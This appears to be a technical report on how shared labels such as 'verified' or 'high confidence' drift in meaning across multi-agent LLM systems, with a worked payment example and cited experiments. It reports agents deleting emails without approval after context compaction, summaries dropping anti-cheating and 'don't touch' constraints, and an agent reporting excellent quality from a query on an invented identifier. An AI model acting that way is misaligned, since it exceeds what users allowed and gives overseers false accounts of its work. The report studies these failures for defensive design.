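# Semantic drift in shared labels across multi-component AI agent systems

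## What labels do in an agent system and what it means for one to drift

An AI agent system is a set of programs, some running large language models, that divide a task and exchange messages. Many of these messages carry labels, which are short values such as "high confidence", "read-only", "approved" or "verified" that let the receiving program act without redoing the work behind them. Semantic drift is a growing difference between the rule one program uses to assign a label and the rule another uses to act on it, while the label itself stays the same. Nothing crashes, because the messages still have the right form. The checks that depend on the label keep running, but they no longer check what their designers intended.

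### Agents, tools, hosts and servers

A language model alone produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a three-step loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through whatever tools it has, and observes the outcome before starting again. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database query or a bank transfer.

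The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model, and a server is a program that offers it tools. According to MCP's *Tools* page (2026), each tool has a name, a description, a schema (a formal description of the inputs it accepts) and optional annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. Under MCP's *Architecture* (2026), a server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. Servers and clients (the host's connections to them) also "evolve independently". This isolation is good for security, but it means that a server's author writes a label without seeing what any particular host will do with it, and that either side can change its rule without the other being notified.

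A component is any part of an agent system that writes or reads labels, such as a model, tool, memory, gateway or monitor. The component that assigns a label is the producer, and the component that acts on it is the consumer. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) divides these roles further. It separates the producer of an assertion from its issuer, because one program may record an event and another may vouch for the record. It also separates the verifier, which checks the assertion, from the relying party, which decides what to do about it. Most of what follows needs only the producer and consumer roles.

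### A payment system with four labels

A company might pay its suppliers through an agent system. A reader agent extracts bank details from suppliers' emails. An analyst agent checks them, a planner agent decides whether to pay, and a payment tool sends the money. A monitor watches the traffic and alerts a person in the accounts department when a payment looks risky.

Four labels pass through this system, and they fall into three families. Confidence labels indicate how likely a result is to be right. Permission labels indicate what a tool may safely do or what somebody has authorised. Provenance labels record where information came from and what happened to it on the way. The table describes the four labels on the day the company switches the system on.

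| Label | Written definition | Producer's rule | Consumer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "high confidence" (confidence) | The extracted account number is very likely correct | The reader assigns it when its score for the extraction exceeds 0.9 | The analyst does not reread the email |
| "verified" (provenance) | The supplier has confirmed the account outside the email thread | The analyst assigns it when the account matches a register that staff fill in by phone | The planner permits payment to a new account |
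| "approved" (permission) | A manager agrees to this payment | The planner assigns it after a manager signs off the invoice | The payment tool sends the money without asking again |
| "non-destructive" (permission) | The tool only adds to its environment | The payment tool's author sets it, because a payment adds a record and deletes none | The host shows no warning, and the monitor treats the payment as reversible |

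The last three columns are the three parts of a label's meaning. The written definition, if there is one, is in a schema, manual or prompt. The producer's rule may be a line of code with a threshold, but where a language model chooses the label, the rule is whatever the model's training and instructions lead it to do, and nobody can read that rule directly. The consumer's rule is how the label changes what the consumer does next. This third part is easy to overlook, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) start from it when they assess proposals for new annotations. They reason that if an annotation doesn't change any concrete action by a client, it probably does not belong in the protocol.

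Auditors and managers read the definition. The two rules decide where the money goes.

A short label leaves a lot of room for the three parts to differ. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for distributed agents, gives the example of a confidence score of 0.87, which may reflect real calibration (a match between stated confidence and how often such statements prove correct), a rule of thumb, or the provider's own opinion of its work. "Verified" is also ambiguous, and Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that the field uses it for two questions. The first is whether an action keeps to the rules, for instance by staying under budget and calling only permitted tools. This has a yes-or-no answer that can be confirmed later from the record. The second is whether the action does what the user wanted, which has no such answer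 because nobody can inspect the user's intention afterwards, and user feedback is a noisy substitute. They would have systems report a pass or fail on the first question and an openly uncertain estimate on the second. In the payment system, "verified" on a finished transfer could mean that the sum was within the limit, or that the money went to the firm the manager had in mind.

### How a label drifts

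Suppose that confirmation by phone takes two days and suppliers complain. The team that maintains the analyst changes it to assign "verified" when the account number has a valid format and the name in the email matches the name on the invoice. Nobody changes the planner, which still permits payment to any new account with that label. If a criminal now writes in a supplier's name and gives a valid account number of his own, the analyst will label the account "verified" and the planner will permit the payment.

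One can measure the gap as the share of payments labeled "verified" whose account no supplier has confirmed. This share is close to zero at launch, then rises after the update as suppliers change banks and staff stop maintaining the register. The rule change behind a drift can happen in a single afternoon, although the word "drift" suggests something gradual.

A change on the consumer's side can also cause the gap. If the planner's developers decide that "verified" suppliers may also exceed the payment limit, they are using the label for something the analyst's rule, which hasn't changed, was never designed to support. If an editor rewrites the definition and leaves both programs alone, the two rules still agree with each other, but the auditors misread the label. If the producer becomes too strict, it holds up good payments and the accounts department will hear about them within days, but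 if it becomes too lax, nobody complains until money goes missing. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, describe the same two outcomes for a pair of agents that read "high-risk" differently.

Ordinary message checks do not catch any of this. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 protocols for communication between agents and found mature support for transport and message formats, but little for clarifying or confirming what a message means. MCP and A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, ensure that a message is well formed, but not that two agents interpret it the same way. KQML and FIPA-ACL, agent languages from the 1990s and early 2000s, attached formal semantics to each type of message, but they depended on ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a domain) that people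 had to build by hand and that were often too brittle for open-ended settings. The newer protocols are much easier to adopt, but they leave agreement on meaning to prompts and wrapper code.

Cryptography does not help much either. Li and Xia distinguish several properties of an assertion, including authenticity (it comes from the stated issuer), integrity (it has not changed since it was issued) and semantic conformance (its fields follow an agreed schema and interpretation). A digital signature on the analyst's message would establish the first two even though the meaning of "verified" has drifted. Drift breaks the third, because the label no longer follows the agreed interpretation. Automatic schema validation would not detect this, since "verified" is still a permitted value.

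### Problems that look like drift

The label "non-destructive" in the table was understood differently by the tool's side and the monitor's side from the start, so it never drifted. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* documentation, an author can declare a tool non-destructive if it performs only additive updates, and a payment tool that adds a line to a ledger arguably qualifies. Whoever wrote the monitor took the word to mean that a person could undo the action, which may well be false of a bank transfer. Reid and colleagues call this "semantic divergence" and expect it wherever agents from different organisations exchange messages without a common vocabulary. A field named "authorised", for example, can have a different operational meaning on each side, and the failure is silent because each agent acts consistently on its own reading. This report uses "drift" for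 such mismatches too, where the history makes no difference, because the effects are the same. The consumer relies on something the producer never established, and an engineer who finds the mismatch a year later may have no record of whether it developed later or was always there.

A label is false when it is wrong by its producer's own definition. The MCP maintainers give the example of a server that declares its tool read-only but deletes the user's files. "Read-only" means the same thing to both sides, so a better definition would not help. The defence is to decide which servers to trust and to run tools where they cannot do damage. A label can also be false unintentionally. If the analyst's model writes "verified" without having consulted the register, that is an error, however often it happens.

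A label can be lost between agents, as when the reader marks a blurred account number "low confidence", the analyst leaves the mark out of its summary, and the planner goes ahead without the warning. To prevent such losses, Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of passing free text, so that missing information shows up as an empty field. In their example, a travel-booking agent that receives a plain-text request guesses the departure airport and cabin class, but the same agent given a form finds those two fields empty and asks. Forms don't expose drift in this way, because a drifted label still fills its field. Reid and colleagues concede that agents sharing a schema can still attach different meanings to what its fields contain.

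**A label can be correct when it is set but out of date when it is used.** Suppose a manager approves an invoice on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday, but the payment tool acts on the original approval on Wednesday. This is usually not drift, because everyone agrees about what "approved" means and the label was true on Monday. According to Li and Xia, one question an outside party has to settle before relying on an agent's action is whether an earlier authorisation is still valid after revocation. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) classes the problem as temporal, together with an old security problem in which a program checks a fact and the fact changes before the program uses it. The usual fix is an expiry time or a second check at the moment of payment. Such cases can still involve a mismatch of meaning. If the manager means "I agree as of now" and the tool's rule is "valid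 until someone objects", the two differ about how long an approval lasts.

### Concept change in ontologies

People who maintain thesauri and ontologies were dealing with terms that change meaning before language-model agents existed, although most systems built on these vocabularies assume for simplicity that the concepts in them are stable. *Concept drift and how to identify it* (Wang, Schlobach and Klein, 2011) describes a concept by its name, its definition (the "intension", or the properties that belong to it) and the things it covers (the "extension"), all of which can change. The paper's main example is the European Union, which was previously named the European Community. Reference works defined it in 1979 as a common denominator for three separate communities and in 2010 as an economic and political union. Its membership grew from 25 to 27 countries between 2006 and 2007, while the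 name stayed the same.

Wang, Schlobach and Klein leave open the philosophical question of whether a single concept persists through all these changes or each moment has its own concept, which morphs into a very similar one at the next. They supply methods for either view. In agent systems the question is resolved crudely, because a program compares strings and so treats "verified" today and "verified" last year as the same label, regardless of any changes in between.

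Their account fits agent labels quite well once the consumer is added. The name is the label itself, which is fixed by definition. The intension corresponds to the written definition, and the extension is the set of cases that the producer marks. The consumer has no counterpart in the scheme because a thesaurus entry doesn't trigger actions such as payments. Adding the consumer's rule helps separate harmless changes from harmful ones. If the company signs up forty new suppliers and staff phone every one of them, the extension of "verified" grows but the label has not drifted. A jump in the number of "verified" accounts is therefore only a reason to check the analyst's rule. A later paper, *On the Semantics of Concept Drift*, follows the philosopher Gottlob Frege in placing a concept's sense in its intension, which also implies that new members alone do not give a term a new sense.

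"Concept drift" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, where it refers to a trained model losing predictive power as the world changes. People who work on agents haven't settled on one meaning for "semantic drift" either. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, comes closest to the sense used here. He applies the term to factory agents whose interpretations of shared concepts diverge over time, and reports a platform on which one agent could use version 1 of the equipment definitions while another used version 2. *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (2026) calls much the same thing "ontological drift" and gives the example of one agent that defines a "User" as a database entry and another that defines it as the currently active session.

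Other authors use "semantic drift" differently. Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) uses it for an agent's gradual departure from its original task, as when a financial analyst agent shifts from talking about risk to talking about opportunity. Its figures come from simulation. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term for content that changes along a chain of agents, and measures it by having a language model compare a finished advertisement with the product report at the start of the chain. In both cases the text itself changes, so comparing early and late text can reveal the drift. Rath's stability index, for example, includes a similarity score between an agent's outputs at different times. That score would be perfect for a label that has always read "verified", even if its meaning had changed.

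## How a label changes meaning as it passes from component to component

Suppose the analyst agent in the payment system finds a new bank account that no supplier has confirmed by phone, and labels it "unverified". The label has to get through six steps to stop a payment. The analyst assigns it and writes it into a message. A model summarises the message, and a form supplies a default value if the summary leaves the label out. A gateway then translates the form into the bank's own status values, and the payment tool acts on what it receives. The label's meaning can change at any of these steps, and each extra hop (a transfer from one component to the next) adds another chance of this.

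### From assignment to action

A language model that assigns a label has to choose a word to express how sure it is. People do this fairly consistently, but language models probably don't, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), which also cites evidence that training on human ratings biases models towards confident answers. The analyst might therefore label a sparse record "unverified" one day and an equally sparse one "verified" the next.

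When an agent writes a label into a message, it leaves out most of the information behind that label. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an agent torn between two options can fill in a field with the same value as an agent that was certain. They call the effect "confidence laundering" because a complete, well-formed message looks more reliable than the decision that produced it. In their tests, receiving models were less overconfident when a signal of the sender's uncertainty came with the message.

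A warning can reach its recipient without showing what it applies to, a risk that *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls "structural flattening". If the message has a single status field for the whole invoice, "unverified" no longer refers specifically to the account number, and a manager who recognises the invoice may approve it. Some formats have no place for the warning. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a pipeline whose knowledge format did not adequately separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so its answers presented all of them with equal confidence.

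Researchers have measured the summarising step better than the others. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news story about library renovations through 100 successive calls to one model, telling it each time to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran the chain 100 times. The city's name survived in every run, while hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one call. The label "unverified" is much more like a hedge than a place name, so a free-text summary is a bad place to keep it.

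When an agent's session outgrows the amount of text its model can take in, the surrounding software replaces the history with a summary, a step developers call compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three anti-cheating rules through repeated compactions on programming tasks. The summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary had dropped a rule, nothing restated it. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model tested, dropped 2.73 rules per compaction, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

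Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions lost 36.8% of users' instructions about what not to touch, but only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build. They hypothesise that a model's summary keeps what is necessary to continue the task, and a prohibition is necessary only to continue it correctly. In the payment system, the label "unverified" works as a prohibition.

A missing label becomes drift only when the next component fills the gap with its own value. If the payment form has a box for "account in doubt" and the summary doesn't mention any doubt, the box stays empty and the gateway treats the account as clean. Chethan describes such a case in a factory analytics system. Asked about quality problems at a bonding station, an agent queried a station called "BOND-1", which did not exist. The database returned no rows. The agent took that to mean no failures and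 reported excellent quality at the bonding station, which had the line's highest rate of defect reports that week.

Translation causes trouble when the two sets of values don't match. If the bank accepts only "clear" and "hold", the person who writes the gateway has to map "unverified" to one of them, and the bank gets no sign that there was a choice. *Semantic Consensus* (Acharya, 2026) notes that "resolved" and "completed" may be synonyms in one company's process and separate states in another's. Values that are spelled the same can also differ in meaning. In Chethan's system, "S4" is a valid station in both the aerospace and the pharmaceutical configuration, but it is a bonding station in the aerospace one and a tablet press in the pharmaceutical one. When a gateway translates a value out and back, the result may differ from the original.

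The last step is the action, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a scripted message told it to carry on, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. One possible reason is that a summary can also change the task itself. For example, one summary described the job as deleting promotional mail.

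Two components can also act differently on a label that reaches both intact. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026) makes this a design goal. Each agent scores an incoming message field by field against its own role, so a compliance agent may accept what a quality reviewer rejects. Xu's evidence comes from running the protocol in his own company, not from comparing it with other designs.

### A hop as a table of probabilities

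The combined effect of several hops is easy to calculate if each hop is represented as a table that gives the chance of reading one value as another. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Value sent | Read as "unverified" | Read as "verified" |
|---|---|---|
| "unverified" | 95% | 5% |
| "verified" | 1% | 99% |

To get the table for two hops, multiply this table by itself as a matrix. An unverified account still reads "unverified" after two hops if both readings are right (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025), or if the first is wrong and the second happens to turn it back (0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005). That makes 90.3%. For n hops the chance is

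1/6 + (5/6)(0.94)ⁿ

where 0.94 is 1 − 0.05 − 0.01, and 1/6 is 0.01 divided by the sum of the two error rates. The result is 78% after five hops and 62% after ten. An account that really is verified does much better, and still reads "verified" 92% of the time after ten hops.

If 100 of 1,000 accounts are unverified, about 38 of those 100 will be labeled "verified" after ten hops, along with about 831 accounts that are correctly labeled "verified". Only 4.4% of the "verified" labels will be wrong, so an auditor who checks ten of them at random has about a 64% chance of finding no errors.

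As n grows, the formula approaches 1/6 whatever the account's true status. The label then reflects only the ratio of the two error rates and carries no information about the account. Ghafouri and Ferrara observed a similar pattern in how certain a text sounds. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, which scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 hops, all ten scored near 4.4, with only a faint trace of their original order.

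The formula assumes that every hop has the same table, but real hops differ. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had models relay briefs of twelve facts over six hops in five message formats. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable at the end in every format, and most of the small loss occurred when the model first put the brief into the format. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, between 61% and 82% of the facts survived. Zeng instructed the models to pass everything on, and attributes the steeper losses in other work, including one five-stage experiment, to chains whose stages transform the content. A 5% error rate is therefore much too high for a strong model copying a fixed field and too low for an agent that repeatedly compacts its own instructions. The calculation can account for these differences by multiplying a separate table for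 each hop.

The other assumption, that errors at different hops are independent, is harder to repair. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false figures in a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports, and put the same automatic number check at each of the three handoffs. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures. If the misses were independent, 10.6% of the figures would have slipped past all three. But the checks together caught only 76.9%, so 23.1% slipped past, more than twice the prediction. The first check alone had caught 75.4%, which means the other two mostly caught what it had already found. (The finished reports contained 16.2% of the false figures, because agents drop or change some numbers as they rewrite. Singh and Pawar compare their prediction with this lower number and put the gap down to reformatted figures.)

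Components that share a model are likely to misread the same accounts, because wording that misleads one copy will tend to mislead the next. In the extreme case, every component misreads the same 5% of unverified accounts and none misreads the rest. The components then still read 95% correctly after ten hops, which is much better than 62%. Shared errors become a problem when the company adds a second reader as a safeguard. In this case, a second copy of the same model would catch none of the first copy's errors, so both would misread an unverified account 5% of the time, compared with 0.25% for two independent readers.

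When components share a prompt, one edit to it changes how all of them handle the label. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that restrictive prompts reduced distortion in chains of translations. When *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier relay experiment without its instruction to be accurate, the messages lost fidelity faster. Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model and one prompt throughout, so their result can't show whether a chain of different models or prompts would settle on the same default.

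### Why permissive errors persist

As with changes to the producer's rule, only strict misreadings draw complaints. A planner that misreads an unverified account as "verified" pays it without asking anyone, so nobody has a reason to check.

The components won't correct the error themselves. Zeng replaced one person's name with a plausible wrong one halfway through a chain of small models, and the wrong name survived the next three hops in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message indicated the right name, so the models couldn't restore it. A bare "verified" likewise gives later components no way to recover its original meaning. An error that made the label too strict would persist in the same way until somebody complained about a late payment.

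Correcting only strict errors makes unverified accounts less likely to be read correctly after several hops. Suppose complaints lead engineers to cut the strict error rate from 1% to 0.1%, while the permissive rate stays at 5%. The system makes fewer errors at each hop, but fewer strict errors change a wrong "verified" back to "unverified". The share of unverified accounts in the table that still read correctly after ten hops falls only slightly, from 62% to 60%, but in the long run it falls from 17% to 2%. Complaints can also raise the permissive rate, as happened when suppliers' impatience led the analyst's team to drop the phone call.

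Checking only the final report is a weak remedy. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the source documents, spotted 72.0% of the false figures right after they entered the pipeline but only 50.9% in the final report. By then a wrong cost figure had become a growth rate and then a sentence about supply chains. A single check at the end left 58.4% of the false figures in place in their experiment, compared with 60.7% with no check and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. However, the end check could flag a figure but not correct it, which makes this comparison less informative. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* similarly attributes the drift in its advertisements to later agents having no access to the original report.

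A permissive error can even gain support as it passes between agents. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent's false output enters a shared workspace, other agents adapt to it, and it comes to look like ground truth. They add that current benchmarks test how easily agents adopt a wrong answer but not whether an adopted answer resists correction. Xu worries about echoes, where an agent's own claim comes back from another agent in different words and looks like independent confirmation. His protocol attaches a list of ancestors to each message so that the agent can recognise its own work.

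### Three sources of drift in a factory system

Most of this evidence concerns facts, hedges and instructions, because few people have observed labels drifting between working agents. Chethan has, and reports three sources of drift from validating a multi-agent analytics platform.

Agents did not share tools. The main access point offered four and the gateway that was supposed to combine them offered none, so two agents given the same question produced structurally different answers. Nothing kept agents on the same version of the factory's definitions, a problem that version rules are meant to prevent. Tools also accepted free text as identifiers, so agents could refer to one machining station as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", though only "S1" matched the definitions. Giving one thing several names is the reverse of label drift, but it leads to drift once a consumer has to guess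 which names belong together. Chethan does not report how often any of these three problems occurred.

The paper's controlled experiment used a different system, a simulated factory with six industry configurations. Chethan put 72 ordinary questions, twelve per configuration, to the model Qwen3-32B. The tools accepted only identifiers from the configuration's own list in one condition and any text in the other. The model invented 31 identifiers (43%) with free text and none with the list. The free-text rate ranged from 33% to 50% across the six industries.

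The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened to the invented identifiers. According to the text, 27 of the 31 led to empty results, which the agent took to mean "no data available" or "no issues found", and the other four caused database errors. The results table lists the 27 empty results as valid queries, separate from the 31 inventions and 14 correct results. If the text is right, about seven in eight inventions failed silently and in the permissive direction, but 27 of the 72 queries are unaccounted for.

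The experiment shows that a model left to guess an identifier often guesses wrong. It does not measure drift, because it does not compare how two agents use the same term, and an invented station name is wrong under any definition. Chethan also concedes that a plain list of permitted values would probably prevent most of the invented values without the richer definitions the paper proposes. A list would not prevent confusion over "S4", which is a permitted value in both factories.

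### Two frameworks tested in simulation

Two other papers from 2026 give broader accounts of drift, but none of their numbers come from running agents. In *Agent Drift*, Rath simulated 847 workflows that imitate systems built on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. Task success was 87.3% in the stable systems and 50.6% in the drifting ones, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The simulator's parameters also determined which answers counted as correct. The limitations section nevertheless refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to 18-month observation windows, so a reader who starts there could easily mistake the results for field measurements.

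The effects of Rath's remedies are projections too. Periodically compressing agents' histories cuts drift by 51.9% in the simulation. With real models, Salle and Wang and their colleagues found that compressing histories causes agents to lose their constraints. A better summariser might avoid this, but Rath did not test one. Rath's categories of drift are useful as hypotheses, but the percentages should not guide decisions about real systems.

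Acharya's Semantic Consensus Framework is a proposed software layer between agents and their tools. Each agent registers each action before taking it, a shared vocabulary maps synonyms to one term, and a detector checks for conflicts, such as one agent approving a loan that another is rejecting. Acharya tested it in 600 simulated runs that imitated three agent frameworks, without a live language model. It detected 65.2% of the conflicts, and 27.9% of its alarms were genuine.

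In the paper's main result, every workflow finished with the framework, compared with 25.1% with a judge that reviews actions afterwards. Acharya set the judge's accuracy in advance from figures reported elsewhere rather than measuring it. The 100% completion rate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a missed conflict as causing complete workflow failure, because the framework missed more than a third of conflicts.

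Removing the shared vocabulary, the component most directly relevant to drift, made almost no difference. Without it, the framework detected 65.4% of conflicts and 28.7% of its alarms were genuine, both marginally better than with it. Acharya expects a larger benefit in real deployments, where wording varies more, but has not yet tested the framework on live agents. A separate drift monitor logged 1,349 events across the runs, but Acharya does not report how many were real divergences.

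## Why the same confidence score means different things

The reader agent in the payment system labels an account number "high confidence" when its score for the extraction exceeds 0.9. The rule sets an exact threshold but does not define what the score measures. Developers use the word "confidence" for at least five quantities. Most run from 0 to 1, so a program written for one will accept another without raising an error.

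### Five quantities called confidence

| Quantity | How a system computes it | What 0.9 would mean for an account number |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its answer | The model was likely to write exactly this text |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | The model wrote "90%" |
| Agreement among samples | Ask the same question several times and count the most common answer | Nine runs out of ten gave this number |
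| Retrieval score | Convert the question and a document into lists of numbers and measure how closely the two lists match | The email is close in topic to the question |
| Checked forecast | Compare past predictions with what happened | In similar past cases, nine numbers out of ten were correct |

Only the last row refers to how often the system is right. The other four may correlate with accuracy, but someone has to check how closely.

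Even token probability comes in several versions. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives each a probability. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, a method for measuring uncertainty in teams of agents, score a whole answer as

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and yₜ is its t-th token. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so longer answers get lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.98, an account number of five tokens scores 0.904 and passes the reader's threshold. The same number with the bank's name and address, at twenty tokens, scores 0.668 and fails.

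Some systems correct for length by averaging over the tokens, but the resulting score has its own failures. Li and colleagues compared such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would get 50%. With the model Llama 4 Scout, the product of the probabilities averaged 62.7% across ten settings, and the length-corrected score averaged 58.5%. On hard arithmetic problems that agents had debated, the length-corrected score got 36.0%, which means wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones.

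Agreement among samples measures how stable an answer is, so a model that misreads a smudged 7 as a 1 every time gets a perfect agreement score. A retrieval score measures closeness in topic, so an email with the supplier's old account number can score as high as one with the new number.

### Calibration and a gate at 0.9

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers among those given that score. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* defines this as p(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂, where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct answer and p̂ is the confidence score. A calibrated model that reports 0.45 on a hundred questions gets about 45 of them right.

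Suppose the company has two reader agents, and both report 0.9 confidence for every account number. Agent A is right 90% of the time and agent B 60%. A gate that passes everything at 0.9 lets through 100 wrong numbers per thousand from A and 400 from B. If the company replaces A with B, the errors quadruple but the messages look the same. If it sends half the emails to each agent, the gate passes 250 errors per thousand overall, which doesn't match either agent's error rate.

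Checking fifty of each agent's answers by hand would reveal a gap this large, since about 45 of A's would be right and about 30 of B's. The company could then have the gateway translate B's 0.9 into 0.6. The score would then match B's accuracy, but a gate at 0.9 would reject all of B's work, including the 600 correct numbers in every thousand. To separate correct numbers from incorrect ones, B's score also has to be higher when B is right. This property is called discrimination, and AUROC measures it. A score can match an agent's accuracy without having this property, and vice versa.

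Calibration also depends on which cases come in. An agent might report 0.9 for every invoice and be right on 98% of typed invoices but only 50% of scanned ones. If one invoice in six is a scan, the agent is right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated. If scans rise to half of the total, it is right 74% of the time, and the gate lets more errors through. Nobody has changed a rule, so this is closer to what machine-learning researchers call concept drift than to semantic drift.

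### What a model's stated confidence is worth

Developers often rely on stated confidence because many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, and asking for a number takes almost no extra work. With small models, the number can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model reported near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but answered only 57.2% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 55.4%. A measure of how widely the model had spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 70.1%, and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached up to 83.7%. The model therefore had information about its own accuracy that its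 stated confidence did not reflect.

Cacioli also reports 99.9% for a score based on ten samples per question, but that score counts how many of the samples were correct, which requires the answer key. A working system doesn't have the answer key, so it can only count how many samples agree.

Cacioli then trained the model to state better confidence scores. The target for each question was the share of the ten samples that were correct. The planned version kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, so almost every target was high and the model learned to report high confidence whatever the question. After Cacioli removed this filter, AUROC rose to 77.4%, but the model's accuracy on the questions fell to 49.7%. This follow-up was unplanned and needs replication.

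The retrained model almost always reported a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it marked 5% and 77.1% of those it marked 95%. Before retraining, a gate at 0.9 would have passed nearly every answer, and roughly 57% of those were right. Afterwards it would have passed about half, of which 77% were right. This is an improvement, but a consumer of the score would see only the same field with the same kind of number in it.

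Larger models can do better. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, also mainly on trivia questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 71% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. Cacioli prompted for a percentage and Kumaran and colleagues for a verbal category, so model size may not explain the whole difference in results.

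Kumaran and colleagues mainly investigated where a model's stated confidence comes from. They took the model's internal activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and copied them into the same position after a high-confidence answer. The model then reported lower confidence in the second answer, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying activations between two high-confidence answers had much less effect. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked. The stored evaluation also accounted for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. A developer who replaces stated confidence with token probabilities, or the reverse, perhaps because a new supplier offers only one of them, therefore changes what the confidence field measures.

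When an agent works through many steps, its confidence score may refer to a single step or to the whole task. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each of two steps may complete the whole task anywhere from 80% to 90% of the time, depending on how often it gets both steps wrong in the same run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. A confidence threshold tuned on short tasks could therefore be too lenient on long ones.

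### Answers that come with no score

Many messages between agents carry no confidence score, and the consumer treats a plain answer as a confident one. The more often the sender guesses, the less the consumer should do this. A developer can measure guessing by giving the model questions it may decline to answer. The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either answered wrongly or declined.

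If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest, the share of its answers that are right is

k / (k + (1 − k)g)

The table applies this formula to four invented models, each of which answers half of the questions correctly.

| Model | Wrong guesses when it does not know | Share of its answers that are right, if k = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 59% | 63% |
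| Model 2 | 50% | 67% |
| Model 3 | 11% | 90% |
| Model 4 | 4% | 96% |

Models differ in how much they know, so a model with a higher guessing rate can still give more reliable answers. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 59% is right in 87% of the answers it gives. One that answers only 30% correctly and has a guessing rate of 11% is right in 80%. The guessing rate alone doesn't show which model to trust, but replacing an agent's model may greatly change how reliable a plain answer is.

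### "Likely" in two official vocabularies

Words such as "likely" are labels too, and two large institutions have given them numerical definitions. For US intelligence reports, *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), divides the scale from 1% to 99% into seven bands and puts "likely" at 55–80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a scale from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). A Canadian explainer of that scale, *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, defines "likely" as over 66% to 100%, with "fuzzy boundaries".

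The American intelligence standard ICD 203 and the IPCC scale used by climate scientists both define "likely", but their ranges overlap only between 66% and 80%. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. At 85%, the analyst has to write "very likely", while the climate scientist can still write "likely". Of a thousand claims correctly labelled "likely", up to 450 could prove false under ICD 203 and up to 340 under the IPCC scale. An agent that summarises both kinds of report will probably copy the word without recording which scale it came from.

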